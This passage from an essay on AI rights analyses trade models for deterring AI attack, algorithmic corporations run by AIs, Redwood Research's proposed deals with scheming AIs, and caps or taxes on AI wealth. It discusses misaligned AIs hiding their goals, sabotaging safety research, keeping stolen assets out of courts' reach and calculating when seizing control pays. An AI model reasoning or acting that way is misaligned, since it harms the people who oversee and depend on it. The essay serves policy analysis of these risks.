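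In Salib and Goldstein's model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have got from a successful surprise attack. The model leaves out discounting, which they say would generally just require more trades. That is true only for a very patient AI. With a discount factor of 0.99 per trade, an endless series of trades is worth only 300 today, and the factor would have to be above 0.9994 for the total to exceed 5,000. They describe their numbers as schematic, and larger trades would help. At 0.99, an endless series of trades worth 100 each is worth 10,000 today. But an AI whose developer will replace it after 1,000 trades of the original size can earn at most 3,000, so it would need protection from replacement as well as the right to trade.

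Rights don't remove the other reason to attack, which is fear of being attacked. Suppose lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side. A side that chooses to trade but is attacked gets nothing, so it should trade only if it thinks the other side is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. If trade is worth 10,000, that threshold falls to about 17 per cent. Salib and Goldstein hope that enacting the rights would signal that people intend to cooperate.

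They also cite evidence that commerce reduces violence among people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in a randomised experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings make it plausible that trade discourages violence, but they are weaker evidence about AI systems, which can copy themselves and might eventually need nothing that people sell.

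### A company that AIs run

A court that wants to fine an AI must first decide what to fine. This is hard because an agent may start 17 copies of itself, pay to use other companies' models and shut them all down within the hour. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) illustrate the problem with twins, Anna and Betty. Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does, and punishing Anna won't deter Betty if Betty doesn't care about her.

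One proposed solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal entity that people own and AIs run. It can hold compute and money, make contracts, and be sued. Its owners give an AI manager a digital certificate, and the manager can pass limited permissions to other AIs. An action counts as the A-corp's only if it carries the certificate. If the action harms someone, a court can take compensation from the A-corp's assets. The certificate also identifies the owners, who may be liable if they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

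Suppose the proof-searching system manages an A-corp that holds its 1,000 hours of chip time. It has reason to choose its AI helpers carefully, because one with other goals could waste the hours or commit an offence that the A-corp would have to pay for. Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps that trust the wrong AIs to run out of money, leaving those whose AIs work towards consistent goals. Courts could then influence each surviving A-corp as if it were a single agent, without knowing how many AIs it contained.

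But an A-corp can't lose more than it has. Suppose a break-in would gain it $2,000, cause $50,000 of damage and carry a 20 per cent chance of discovery. If the A-corp has $5,000 in assets, its expected loss is $1,000, so the break-in is profitable. If it has $20,000, its expected loss is $4,000, which exceeds the gain. A larger reserve would therefore make the A-corp easier to deter. Regulators could require a minimum balance or insurance, much as Thompson suggests that an AI might post a bond for good behaviour.

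The owners could weaken this deterrent by withdrawing the profits. If they took everything the A-corp earned, its AIs would have little to lose. The AIs could also keep stolen chips or money outside the A-corp, where a court could not seize them until someone found them.

### Deals with AIs that expect replacement

A developer could offer a misaligned AI a deal much sooner than legislators could pass the laws needed to give AI systems rights. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers AIs that hide their real goals and have less than a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control over the future. Such an AI expects to be replaced, and a successor that seized control might have no reason to repay it for any help.

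The developer would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. In return, the AI would reveal that it is misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research, report security flaws it knows about and help make later models safe. The AI and the trustees could spend the money on anything harmless, such as a cause the AI favours or computing time for it to work out what it values. Redwood Research expects most of the money to stay invested until people can check whether the AI did what it promised.

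Such a deal could benefit both sides even if the AI wants as many resources as it can get. Suppose people have a 50 per cent chance of keeping control of the future without the AI's help and a 60 per cent chance with it, while the AI has a 1 per cent chance of gaining control if it refuses. People promise it 5 per cent of all resources if they keep control. On average, the AI can expect 3 per cent of resources instead of 1, and people can expect 57 per cent instead of 50. If the AI doubts the promise, it should still accept as long as it thinks people are more than one-third likely to keep it. If it put the chance at only one in ten, people would have to promise it more than a sixth of all resources, and keeping that promise would leave them with less, on average, than they could expect without its help. An AI whose goals require few resources might accept far less.

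An AI has good reasons to doubt a developer's promise to reward it for admitting that it is misaligned. It can't enforce a contract itself, because it is not a legal person. Once it has made the admission, the developer can retrain it and keep the information, and the AI may not remember the conversation. Developers also routinely put false statements in prompts and try to train models to believe invented facts, so a genuine offer could look like another test. A foundation would help, since the AI would then rely more on its trustees than on the developer. Redwood Research also suggests making small, immediate payments for improvements that people can verify, and adopting a rule that developers never lie in messages carrying a marker that only they can produce.

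The developer also has reasons for doubt. The AI could accept the deal and continue to sabotage work that is hard to check. It might agree in one conversation and have no memory of the deal in the next, although the developer could add a summary to later prompts or train the AI on documents about the agreement. A harmless model might claim to be misaligned to get paid. Redwood Research would therefore keep records of what the AI did so that investigators with better tools could judge its actions years later. This delay would make the offer almost worthless to an AI that heavily discounts future rewards.

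The foundation's fund would be a true reserve, because the AI could leave it unspent and decide later how to use it. Its loss rate would depend on whether the trustees and future governments honoured the agreement. An AI that trusted them would have less reason to hide compute or money of its own.

### Getting rich within the law

Secure property rights might prevent a sudden seizure but still let AIs end up owning almost everything. In the online discussion of *AI rights for human safety*, a reader asked whether capable AIs with property rights "won't … pretty soon and pretty inevitably own all of the property". The reply first pointed to the analysis of whether AIs would keep trading with people. That analysis is relevant to whether people would still have an income, but it doesn't show that there would be any limit on the share of the world AIs would own.

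Suppose AIs own 1 per cent of all wealth, and their holdings grow by 10 per cent a year while everyone else's grow by 2 per cent. AIs would own half of all wealth after about 61 years, even if every trade were lawful and benefited both sides. If their holdings grew by 30 per cent a year, it would take about 19 years.

Salib and Goldstein take seriously the danger that an AI that once needed to cooperate could use its earnings to become so strong that it no longer did. They reply that without rights it would probably have attacked earlier, so rights at worst postpone the conflict. But they assume by definition that attacking is the better choice for these AIs if they have no rights, which makes conflict nearly certain from the start. If the chance of an early conflict were only 20 per cent, giving AIs the means to grow could easily be the greater risk.

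Salib and Goldstein's more practical reply is to attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AIs to improve their own abilities without human oversight, or to buy weapons or political influence. It could also require them to report what they use compute for, and fine them or bar them from certain markets if they broke the rules. Company law offers models for much of this, and Salib and Goldstein develop it in more detail than Thompson or Redwood Research develop any limit on AI wealth. But these duties would restrict what an AI does with its money without limiting how much it could own.

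A cap would limit the total directly. A-corps with the same owners or goals would have to count as one holder, or an AI could avoid the limit by starting another A-corp. The cap would also have to be high enough that obeying the law remained worthwhile. The agent with a 10 per cent chance of gaining control worth 100 obeys the law if it can earn 20 by doing so, but not if a cap holds it to 8. As the agent grows more capable and its chance of success rises, it needs a larger lawful share to deter it from trying to gain control.

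A tax could slow accumulation without setting a maximum. In the example with 10 per cent growth, an annual wealth tax of about 7.3 per cent would keep the AIs' share of wealth constant. At 30 per cent growth, the tax would have to be about 21.5 per cent. The tax affects an AI's decision to save in the same way as a loss rate, so it encourages the AI to spend sooner. It also makes staying within the law less valuable to the AI. Salib and Goldstein note that governments could tax AIs so heavily that their rights became trivial, but that few governments treat foreign companies this way because it would destroy the gains from trade.

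Holdings could also expire. If computing credits lapsed after a year, the proof-searching system could still save some until it learned which method worked, but it could not build up a stock over decades. The rule would have to cover whatever the system got in exchange for the credits, because otherwise it could sell them just before they lapsed and buy new ones with the money. Expiry would also make Redwood Research's deal harder to offer, since the AI is supposed to wait until people can check its conduct, which could take much longer than a year.
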